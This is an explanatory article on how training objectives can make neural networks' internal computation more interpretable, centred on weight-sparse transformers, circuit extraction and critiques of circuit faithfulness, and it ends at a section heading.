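# Training objectives that encourage interpretable internal computation in neural networks

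## How a training signal shapes what happens inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, and most layers then apply a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The intermediate results are called activations. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations still depend on the input.

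During training, a loss function combines the network's errors on a batch of examples into a single number. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back to the input, to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process on new examples, often millions of times.

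Nobody specifies how a trained network should reach its answers. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work this out by studying what the network's parts compute. In a smaller body of research, they instead change the loss or the learning signal during training, hoping that the resulting network will be easier to understand or more robust.

### Terms for the inside of a network

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, such as a text being in French. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the term has no satisfying formal definition. In the simplest case, one neuron (one coordinate of a layer's activations) represents one feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated features.

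Superposition is a proposed explanation for such mixed neurons. A layer of n neurons has only n perpendicular directions but many more that are almost perpendicular, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes superposition as the use of these directions to store more features than the layer has neurons. The features interfere with one another, but this causes little error when few are active at once. Much of the evidence comes from small artificial networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) presents superposition as likely to generalise to real models, but the geometry found in the toy models as much less certain to do so.

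A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that carries out one identifiable task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark.

A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to read a property, such as whether a claim is false, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but as Sharkey and colleagues stress, the network may not use it.

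A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo superposition after training by representing a model's activations as a few active features from a very large set. This process loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 worsened its predictions to the level of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Errors and performance losses like these are among their reasons for wanting networks that are easier to decompose from the start.

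### Why a loss on outputs leaves the inside open

An ordinary loss depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss even if their internal computations differ. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how much freedom this leaves in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function. If W₁ holds the weights from the input x to the hidden layer and W₂ holds those from the hidden layer to the output, the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel in the product, but the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x. Linear networks with more layers allow one such matrix at every hidden layer, as *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) sets out.

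A network's hidden activations can take almost any form while it still solves its task. On a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly. They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons on handwritten digits. They then used an optimisation procedure to reshape its activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, and required every predicted label in the training set to stay the same.

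*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs a recurrent network of four noisy units, whose activity feeds back on itself, and a feed-forward chain. The two have identical input–output laws at the delay at which they respond, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them. Recording from a single interior unit can distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording from all four units takes only about four trials.

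These results concern which solutions exist. Braun and colleagues do not address which one training finds, though they note that gradient descent favors some solutions over others. Their digit network, trained from small random weights, had hidden activations that followed the digit classes even before anyone reshaped them. So although the loss does not determine the internal structure of an ordinarily trained network, that structure is not random, and any term that researchers add to the objective acts on top of existing tendencies.

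### A network that copies two numbers

The effect of such a term is easiest to see in a small network. This one takes two numbers, a and b, passes them through two hidden units and must output a and b. In the simplest solution, W₁ and W₂ are identity matrices, so one hidden unit holds a and the other holds b.

If the hidden layer is rotated by 45 degrees, hidden unit 1 holds (a − b)/√2 and hidden unit 2 holds (a + b)/√2. The output weights undo the rotation. The sum of the two units, divided by √2, is a, and unit 2 minus unit 1, divided by √2, is b. All eight weights now have absolute value 1/√2, about 0.707.

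| | Identity version | Rotated version |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | a | (a − b)/√2 |
| Hidden unit 2 | b | (a + b)/√2 |
| Outputs | a and b | a and b |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 5.66 |
| Nonzero weights | 4 | 8 |

Weight decay, the usual penalty in practice, in its basic form amounts to adding a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. That sum is the same for both versions, and for every angle θ, because each matrix contains cos θ and sin θ twice each and cos² θ + sin² θ = 1. The L1 penalty instead uses the sum of absolute weights, which here is 4(|cos θ| + |sin θ|). This rises from 4 at 0° to 5.66 at 45°, so the L1 penalty, unlike ordinary weight decay, selects the readable version.

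No other solution has weights with a total absolute size below 4. For the network to return a, the products of the weights along all paths from input a to output a must add up to 1. A single path with two weights of 1 achieves this with a total absolute size of 2. Using both hidden units equally takes four weights of 0.707, which total 2.83. The solutions with the smallest total give a and b one hidden unit each, and they differ only in the order and signs of the units.

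*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) states the general rule that rotations and reflections never change the squared penalty, while the absolute penalty stays the same when units swap places but generally changes under rotation. Weight decay still restricts the hidden activations. Braun and colleagues proved that the two-layer linear solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same hidden activations up to rotation and reflection, which rules out the elephants but not the 45-degree version. Researchers can also remove the remaining rotation without an L1 penalty. In *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026), the objective supervises the first hidden coordinate alone, the first two together, and so on up to the full set, which leaves only the signs of the coordinates free.

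The example carries over to some parts of real networks but not others. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before it is not normally equivalent to rotating them after it. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports an experiment that applied a random rotation to a trained layer, froze it and retrained the layers after it. Accuracy fell significantly, so individual neurons do matter there. But in transformers, the architecture of current language models, the rotation symmetry is exact in the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on a theorem that rotating the activations between a transformer's blocks leaves its output unchanged if the adjoining weights are rotated to match. *ARO* (2026) derives the same symmetry for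 all the matrices that touch the residual stream. A loss on outputs therefore does not favor aligning a concept with any single coordinate of the residual stream.

An L1 penalty favours small total weight, which often means few connections. Here this coincides with readability because the task treats a and b separately. The quantities a + b and a − b are also intelligible, and they would be the natural ones on a task about sums and differences. Training transformers with most connections held at exactly zero is a bet that having few connections coincides with readability much more widely.

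### Two learning signals

We can change what training does to a network either by adding a penalty or by changing the signal that determines which way the weights move. Here θ denotes all the weights together, and ∇ denotes the vector of derivatives with respect to them.

Gradient-supervised training needs a known target t for every input x. The loss L compares the network's output f(x) with the target, and the weights move by

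Δθ = −η ∇L(f(x), t),

where η is a small step size. The copying network shows what the formula contains. With the squared-error loss L = ½|e|², where e = W₂W₁x − t is the error, the gradient for W₁ is W₂ᵀe xᵀ. The error has one entry per output, and multiplication by the transposed output weights W₂ᵀ converts it into a separate correction for each hidden unit. For a language model the loss is usually −log p(t | x), so the update raises the probability of the given text. Pretraining works this way, and so does supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the further training of an existing model to imitate given answers.

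Reward-based training, or reinforcement learning (RL), needs no target. The model samples an output y, something assigns it a score R, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual update follows the policy gradient,

E[(R − b) ∇ log p(y | x)],

where E is the average over sampled outputs and b is a baseline, typically an average score for the same prompt. The formula comes from differentiating the expected score, the sum of p(y | x)R over all possible outputs. Only p depends on the weights, and ∇p equals p ∇ log p. Subtracting b leaves the average unchanged because probabilities always sum to 1, so that ∇ log p averages to zero. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, spell out the condition: b may depend on the prompt, and even on the scores of other samples, as long as it is independent of y once the prompt is given.

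Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives the right one with probability 0.2. The score is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. A supervised update raises the right answer's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, with strength 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Under the policy gradient with a baseline of b = 0.2, a right sample raises the logit with strength 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a wrong sample raises it with strength (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04. The average is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Without a baseline, the strength is 0.8 one time in five and zero otherwise, which also averages 0.16 but varies more. Here the average reward-based update has the same direction as the supervised one, scaled down by the model's chance of being right. With longer outputs, the two updates no longer match in this way, because many different texts can get the same score and the score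 does not show which words produced it.

Reward-based training also uses backpropagation. The training program differentiates the log-probability of the sampled output through every layer, as it would for a given answer, but it does not differentiate the score. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study of training on feedback from AI models, defines its loss so that no gradient passes through the advantage, the usual name for R − b. The update therefore contains exact information about how to make the sampled output more likely, but none about how the score would change if the output were slightly different. Because the score is not differentiated, it can come from a source with no derivative, such as a person's rating or a program that runs software tests. The same distinction applies when probes are used as training signals, since a gradient may or may not pass through the probe into the activations.

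Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the gradients for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reward-based training in the same form. Each piece of text contributes the gradient of its log-probability, ∇ log p, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT the texts are given answers and the coefficient is always 1. In reward-based training the model samples the texts itself and the coefficient depends on the score. Some methods, such as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, fall between the two. There the model writes several answers and is then trained to imitate the correct ones, so the coefficient is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones.

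In *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, Portes, Schmid and Murray simulated recurrent networks that learned to steer a cursor. One learning rule sent a vector of errors back through an estimate of the output weights, while the other used a single reward number and random noise in the units. The two rules changed the networks' activity in different directions, clearly enough for the researchers to infer the rule from the activity. This result applies only partly to artificial networks trained with backpropagation, because the difference arose from the supervised rule's imperfect estimate of the output weights. A brain presumably has to use such an estimate, but backpropagation uses the weights themselves. Also, neither formula above contains a term for the hidden activations, so the copying network's hidden layer can still be rotated under both.

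### Measuring interpretability and robustness

To compare how interpretable different training methods make networks, researchers need a quantitative measure, such as circuit size. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) define a node as a single neuron, attention channel, or point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge as one nonzero weight between two nodes. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they delete nodes to find the smallest circuit that still reaches a fixed loss, and they report the geometric mean of the number of edges. In the copying network, the circuit that returns *a* has two edges in the identity version and four in the rotated one.

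Ablation tests check whether a proposed circuit is responsible for the model's performance on a task. Ablating a node means cutting off its normal signal, which Gao and colleagues do by freezing its activation at its average over the training data. A circuit is sufficient if the model still performs the task when they ablate everything else, and necessary if performance collapses when they ablate only the circuit. In the identity version of the copying network, setting hidden unit 1 to zero destroys output a and leaves b intact. In the rotated version, the same change turns both outputs into (a + b)/2.

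Both measures have known weaknesses. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and they spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits to check that a person could follow the algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues report that the result of an ablation test can depend on the ablation method, and that a circuit can match a model well on average over a task but poorly on individual examples. The literature often calls a close match between circuit and model "faithfulness", but here the word means the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes internally, beyond matching its outputs.

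Other researchers rate explanations directly. A person or a language model uses a description of a neuron, such as "active on legal terms", to predict where the neuron will be active in new text, and the accuracy of those predictions is the description's score. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines explanations of single weights. A description can seem plausible without being correct. Sharkey and colleagues point to findings that arbitrary directions in activation space often yield convincing descriptions, and that annotators gave the same directions in BERT, an older language model, very different meanings depending on the texts they saw.

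Even with a complete view of a network, there may be more than one valid explanation of how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a small network that computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Four of 56 candidate logic formulas could be validly mapped onto the same network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and finds that changing the input makes a circuit-finding algorithm return circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. A small circuit that passes its tests may therefore be one of several that would pass.

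A network can be robust without being readable. Robustness here means that a network's behaviour stays stable when its inputs change or when it is trained further. Braun and colleagues calculated the expected loss of their two-layer networks with noise added to the input. The added loss depends only on the product of the two weight matrices, W₂W₁, so robustness to input noise doesn't constrain the hidden layer beyond what the outputs require.

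Noise in the weights is a crude substitute for further training, which also changes the weights, though not at random. With this noise, by contrast, the expected loss grows with the squared size of the hidden activations and of the output weights. In the solutions that minimise this loss, the training data determine how similar the hidden activations are for different inputs. In the digit network, adding idle neurons left every output unchanged but made accuracy fall faster as the weight noise increased. Rotation still makes no difference to the linear result, because the identity and 45-degree versions of the copying network are equally robust to both kinds of noise.

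## Training with most connections set to zero

In the copying network, the L1 penalty applied to the total size of the weights, so it favoured few connections only indirectly. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead fix the number of connections. In November 2025 they described transformers in which nearly every weight is exactly zero and training determines which weights are nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, presents the hypothesis behind the work, that a network with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections per neuron may be easier to understand than an ordinary one.

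Researchers use "sparse" for several properties, which Leo Gao distinguishes in a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally, as in a sparse autoencoder. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero, which implies circuit sparsity if one treats the model's own neurons and residual channels (the individual coordinates of the residual stream) as the features. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, mixture-of-experts models send each token (a word or a fragment of one) through only a few of many subnetworks, but almost all of their weights are nonzero.

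### The training procedure

The architecture is close to that of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Most experiments use eight layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context of 256 tokens. The training text is Python code generated by two GPT-4 base models. It consists of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python. The loss is the usual next-token prediction loss.

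Each training step first updates the weights with AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent that adapts the step size to each weight. It then keeps a fixed fraction of the entries in each weight matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. It does the same to the biases and to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

Suppose a matrix has four entries, 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, and the program keeps the two largest in magnitude, 0.9 and −0.4, and sets the others to zero. If the next update moves the third entry from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the program keeps 0.9 and 0.5 and sets −0.4 to zero. The third entry can return because the program still calculates gradients for entries it has set to zero. Real updates are much smaller than 0.5, so a returning entry can replace only the kept entries closest to zero.

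The model starts out dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. As the number of nonzero weights falls, the learning rate rises in proportion to one over the square root of that number. Without this adjustment, reducing the weights gradually brought no benefit. Every neuron and attention channel also keeps at least four nonzero weights, to reduce the chance that one stops responding to anything.

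Gao and colleagues add mild activation sparsity by keeping only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values at each point where a layer reads, writes or computes. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. They deliberately keep one part of the model dense, a table that adjusts the prediction based on the last token alone, so that the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens often follow which.

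A penalty could in principle replace the hard cut-off. Gao and colleagues tried adding a differentiable estimate of the number of nonzero weights to the loss, but this gave slightly higher loss than the cut-off at every level of sparsity.

### Why few connections should discourage superposition

Limiting the number of connections discourages spreading a concept across several channels, because each channel needs its own weights. If one neuron writes a concept to a single residual channel and five later neurons read it, the model needs six weights. If the concept is spread across four channels, the model needs 24 weights, four to write it and 20 to read it. A dense network already has the extra 18 weights, but a network with a fixed number of nonzero weights has to take them from some other computation. Superposition is still possible, but it has to help the model enough to justify the extra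 connections.

Sparse weights also address the problem of accidental connections. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* documents them in a dense one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, but only 256 residual channels carry information between layers, so the model cannot set each connection between an input and an output independently. The researchers multiplied the matrices together to obtain all of the roughly 331 million direct connections. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01.

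The size of such a model's weights does not show which connections matter. According to Gao's post, the main advantage of weight sparsity is that it is a straightforward way to be sure that the interactions are sparse and contain no such interference.

### Extracting a circuit

In each of the 20 test tasks, the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one task, the tokens are a single and a double quotation mark. In another, they are ".add" and "+=" after a variable name, and the correct one depends on whether an earlier line defined the variable as a set or a string.

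To find the circuit for a task, the pruning program gives every node a mask parameter between −1 and 1. If the parameter is positive, the node works normally, and otherwise the program freezes it at its average activation. The same mask applies to all prompts and all token positions. The program then trains the mask parameters, with the model's weights fixed, to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

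where c sets the price of a node. An on–off switch has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation would give no information about which way to move the parameters. The program therefore substitutes the derivative of a smooth curve, the sigmoid, when it calculates the gradient. At the end it searches for the number of nodes at which the task loss is exactly 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

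Gao and colleagues tuned the settings for this search by running 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task. They also rescaled the pruned model's final outputs to recalibrate its probabilities, though they were not sure this step was principled. The learned masks produced far smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their importance.

### Closing a string

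The smallest circuits are simple enough to follow by hand, given a little background on attention. In an attention head, every token position produces a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the match scores into proportions that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those proportions. This lets a head fetch information from an earlier token.

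In the string-closing task, the prompt contains an opening quotation mark, and the model has to close the string with the same kind. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark. It detects that a string has begun.
2. Another neuron in the same layer is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. It records the type.
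3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last position is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the prompt.
4. A positive result favours a double closing mark and a negative result favours a single one.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those 9. Because there are so few other connections to rule out, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit from the weights without knowing the task beforehand. They also checked one of its nodes on general training text and found that its activation was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. They chose that node as a good example, and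 other nodes in the model respond less cleanly.

### Counting brackets

The bracket-counting circuit determines whether the model outputs one closing bracket, for a flat list, or two, for a nested list. An opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which an attention head in layer 2 sums to form its value. The head's query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every token and outputs the average of their values. If the value is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the average for k opening brackets among n tokens is k/n.

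The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 takes it as a query and makes the double closing bracket more likely only if the match score exceeds a fixed threshold. After some manual simplification, the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

If this description is right, the model should make particular mistakes. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens average to 0.1, the same as one among 10, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When Gao and colleagues made nested lists longer, the unpruned model did begin to close them with a single bracket. They could also cause the opposite error by placing a code comment with an unmatched opening bracket before a flat list, which the model then closed with two brackets.

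Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. This is consistent with their taking a similar average, though a different mechanism could cause the same failure. For the sparse model, the prediction is better evidence than the ablation tests alone, because the researchers derived it from the circuit and then confirmed it on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit.

The small diagram leaves out a lot. Gao and colleagues merged parts that seemed to duplicate each other and checked that this had little effect on the model's predictions. The six channels in the circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the omitted attention channels and neurons add another 1,217. The researchers expect that tracing this circuit without task data would be difficult.

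A circuit that tracks the type of a variable named "current" is understood only in outline. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns it a set or a string. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to look up that place and retrieve the type. The two heads use seven channels, with 100 connections in total.

### Smaller circuits and weaker models

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The ratio was similar at every target loss that Gao and colleagues tried. Ablation tests showed that the circuits were necessary for the tasks.

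For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but raises the pretraining loss. Widening the layers while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same lowers the loss and shrinks the circuits. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and the same number of connections can be arranged in more ways. Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

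A second measure of simplicity gave a different result from circuit size. Gao and colleagues replaced every activation in a circuit with a switch between two values, to test whether features carry information only by being on or off. Among models of the same total size, this worked better in those with more nonzero weights, even though their circuits are larger. Two values may not be enough for a feature like the depth signal in the bracket circuit, whose strength distinguishes text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.

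Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested the main claim by repeating the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks that required matching pronouns to names. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the pronoun tasks. The replication supports the general result but suggests that the size of the effect depends on the task. Drori also disputes whether the pruned circuits reflect what the full models compute.

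*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* studies single weights instead of pruned circuits. The method deletes one nonzero weight from a feed-forward layer, finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write a short Python function that describes those places. It then restores the weight only where the function returns true. The explanation passes if this recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The function must also return true at no more than half of all positions, which rules out overly broad descriptions.

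In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the sampled weights had short explanations that passed reliably on text not used to write them, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. Because these two models differ in training text as well as sparsity, a fairer comparison uses two models with the same architecture trained on the same stories. In that pair, 9.6% of the sampled weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training seems to make single weights easier to explain, though most of the nonzero weights still lack a short explanation that passes.

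### The cost of sparse training

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors (GPUs) get most of their speed from units that multiply dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. These units cannot skip zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix. If 1% of the weights in a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix are nonzero, the chip still carries out all 4.2 million multiplications for each token, although only about 42,000 of them involve a nonzero weight.

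The slower units can skip the zeros, but this was faster only when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Nvidia's chips also support a pattern with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, which at best doubles the speed. Gao and colleagues argue that even a purpose-built chip could not run sparse models as efficiently as dense ones, because it would need extra space for wires that carry each weight to the right place.

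Training also requires gradients for all the weights, including the zeros, to determine which to keep, and AdamW stores running averages for all of them. The model spends much of its training at a higher density than its final one, and many neurons stop responding along the way. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce these inefficiencies. Drori's training code ran about three times faster in his tests, though that gain is still small compared with a factor of 100 to 1,000.

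A sparse network may also need more nonzero weights than a dense network that does the same work. In the one-layer model from the interference study, the direct connections that helped the predictions outnumbered the parameters in the original transformer. The researchers suspect that describing the model with better-chosen features would reduce that number.

Size is a separate difficulty. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later survey of the field, lists this as an open problem. On the harder tasks, some concepts are spread across several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. One possible explanation is that a little superposition is always worth the connections it requires. Another is that the models are too narrow, since their layers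 have thousands of channels while typical sparse autoencoders have millions of features.

Gao and colleagues therefore do not expect anyone to train frontier models this way. They propose a series of interpretable models, up to the capability of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model). Researchers could study these models for patterns that also occur in larger dense models.

### Bridges to a dense model

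Studying a sparse model trained from scratch reveals only how that model works. To learn about an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with bridges. There is a bridge before every attention layer and every feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which maps the dense model's activations to sparse-model activations, and a decoder, which maps them back.

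The training objective adds three terms to the sparse model's ordinary loss. The first measures how accurately the bridges translate each model's activations into the other's. The other two use runs that combine both models. In one, the dense model runs up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model computes the remaining layers. In the other, the sparse model runs first and the dense model finishes. Both terms penalize differences between the combined run's predictions and those of the dense model alone. The objective therefore rewards agreement between the two models at every layer, not only at the output.

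The researchers tested the bridges by editing a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that records the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a double-quoted string, calculated how the channel would have to change to represent a single quotation mark, and used the bridge to convert that change into a change in the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In another test, they edited a channel that tracks whether a line begins with a word such as "while" or "if" and so should end in a colon. This also moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly.

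The edits show that these channels correspond to directions in the dense model that influence its answers, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit to calculate the type of quotation mark. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest next training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal, which would take far less compute than explaining all of a large model's behaviour.

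### Cheaper ways to get sparse connections

Some later work starts from a dense model and makes its connections sparse afterwards. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Between A and B lies a new set of units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. If h is a vector of activations that enters the matrix, the method looks for the A and B that minimise the average of

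|hW − hAB|²,

with a limit on the total number of nonzero entries. The method works on the existing weights, so the only text it needs is a small sample to supply the activations. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small at once, the small errors in each added up. They then trained the nonzero entries further without changing which entries were zero. For comparison they trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.77 million.

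| Method | Training text (tokens) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Factorise the matrices only | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Factorise, then train the nonzero entries | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Train a sparse model from scratch | 2.88 billion | 3.45 |

The factorised model matched the model trained from scratch while using less than 1% as much text. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally small. On the other two, deleting the circuit from the model trained from scratch had almost no effect or improved its performance. The factorised model's circuits were necessary on all four tasks.

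However, the comparison covers only mild sparsity. About 68% of the weights were zero, compared with roughly 99% or more in Gao and colleagues' models, and the model trained from scratch had no activation sparsity. Yan and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix in it. Mild sparsity is a common compromise in small studies too. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) follows Gao and colleagues' training rule, but takes its main circuits from models with 75% of the weights at zero, partly to balance size against readability.

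Other researchers keep the weights dense and make the activations sparse instead, aiming to suit the hardware better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) allows only a few neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at a time. Most neurons then respond to a single concept. The measured relation between width, sparsity and loss suggests that a moderately wider model can make up for extreme activation sparsity. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) combines sparse activations with many small experts to reduce compute.

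*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) restricts where each part of the network may write. Each feed-forward layer contains 768 small experts, one for each residual channel, and a router selects 38 of them for each token. Every expert reads all 768 channels but writes only to its own, so two experts in the same layer cannot overwrite each other. After training on 10 billion tokens, a model with 19 such layers had a loss of 2.417, compared with 2.452 for a dense model that used about the same compute per token. However, it stored 274 million parameters, while the dense model stored 104 million. A standard mixture-of-experts model had a much lower loss than either, at 2.22.

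Mankash and colleagues then had a language model describe each channel from text on which it was strongly active, and tested how much better the description fitted that channel than others. The new architecture scored 0.523, the dense model 0.375 and the standard mixture of experts 0.268. A sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model scored 0.489, so the new model's own channels were about as readable as features that usually take a second network to find. The new architecture avoids the compute demands that limit weight sparsity, but each expert still takes input from all 768 channels. Tracing a readable channel back to its inputs therefore leads to hundreds of weights, whereas a circuit in Gao and colleagues' models might have three or four.

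## Whether sparse circuits describe the real computation

Gao and colleagues' search for a circuit rewards low task loss and a small number of nodes, but it doesn't reward reaching the answer in the same way as the full model. Replacing thousands of nodes with constants creates a different network, which may solve the task by a route that the full model doesn't use. Earlier work on images gave some reason to expect this, because similar masking had produced good performance even from networks with random weights.

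Drori's February 2026 replication mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. He also checked whether they match what the full models do. In the simpler of his two pronoun tasks, the model has to complete a prompt such as "when Leo went home," with "he" or "she". A two-name version adds another person, as in "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", and the pronoun has to match the first name.

### Circuits that the full model does not use

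Drori also ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect a model trained on stories to contain a circuit for this, but the search still found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 is still very few. A small circuit that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the full model performs it that way.

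In one circuit for the simpler pronoun task, all the attention runs through a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the end of the prompt to the name. The search removed the head's query and key nodes, so in the pruned model it attends to every token equally. The pruned model can still do the task because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so even an average over the whole prompt carries the name's gender. The circuit therefore omits the full model's step of locating the name.

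Some nodes had different meanings in the pruned and full models. One took negative values on female names in the pruned model but positive values on male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Someone who labelled these nodes from the circuit alone would mislabel them in the full model.

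In the two-name task, a circuit can follow the wrong rule. Drori ran the search only on prompts with one male and one female name, where two rules give the same answer: choose the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. For "when Leo was at the store, Peter urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Drori repeated the search from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits assigned almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender prompts.

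Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their average activation, as Gao and colleagues did. In hindsight, he thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Not every circuit fails on new inputs, as the successful predictions from the bracket-counting circuit show.

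### What the final normalisation layer hides

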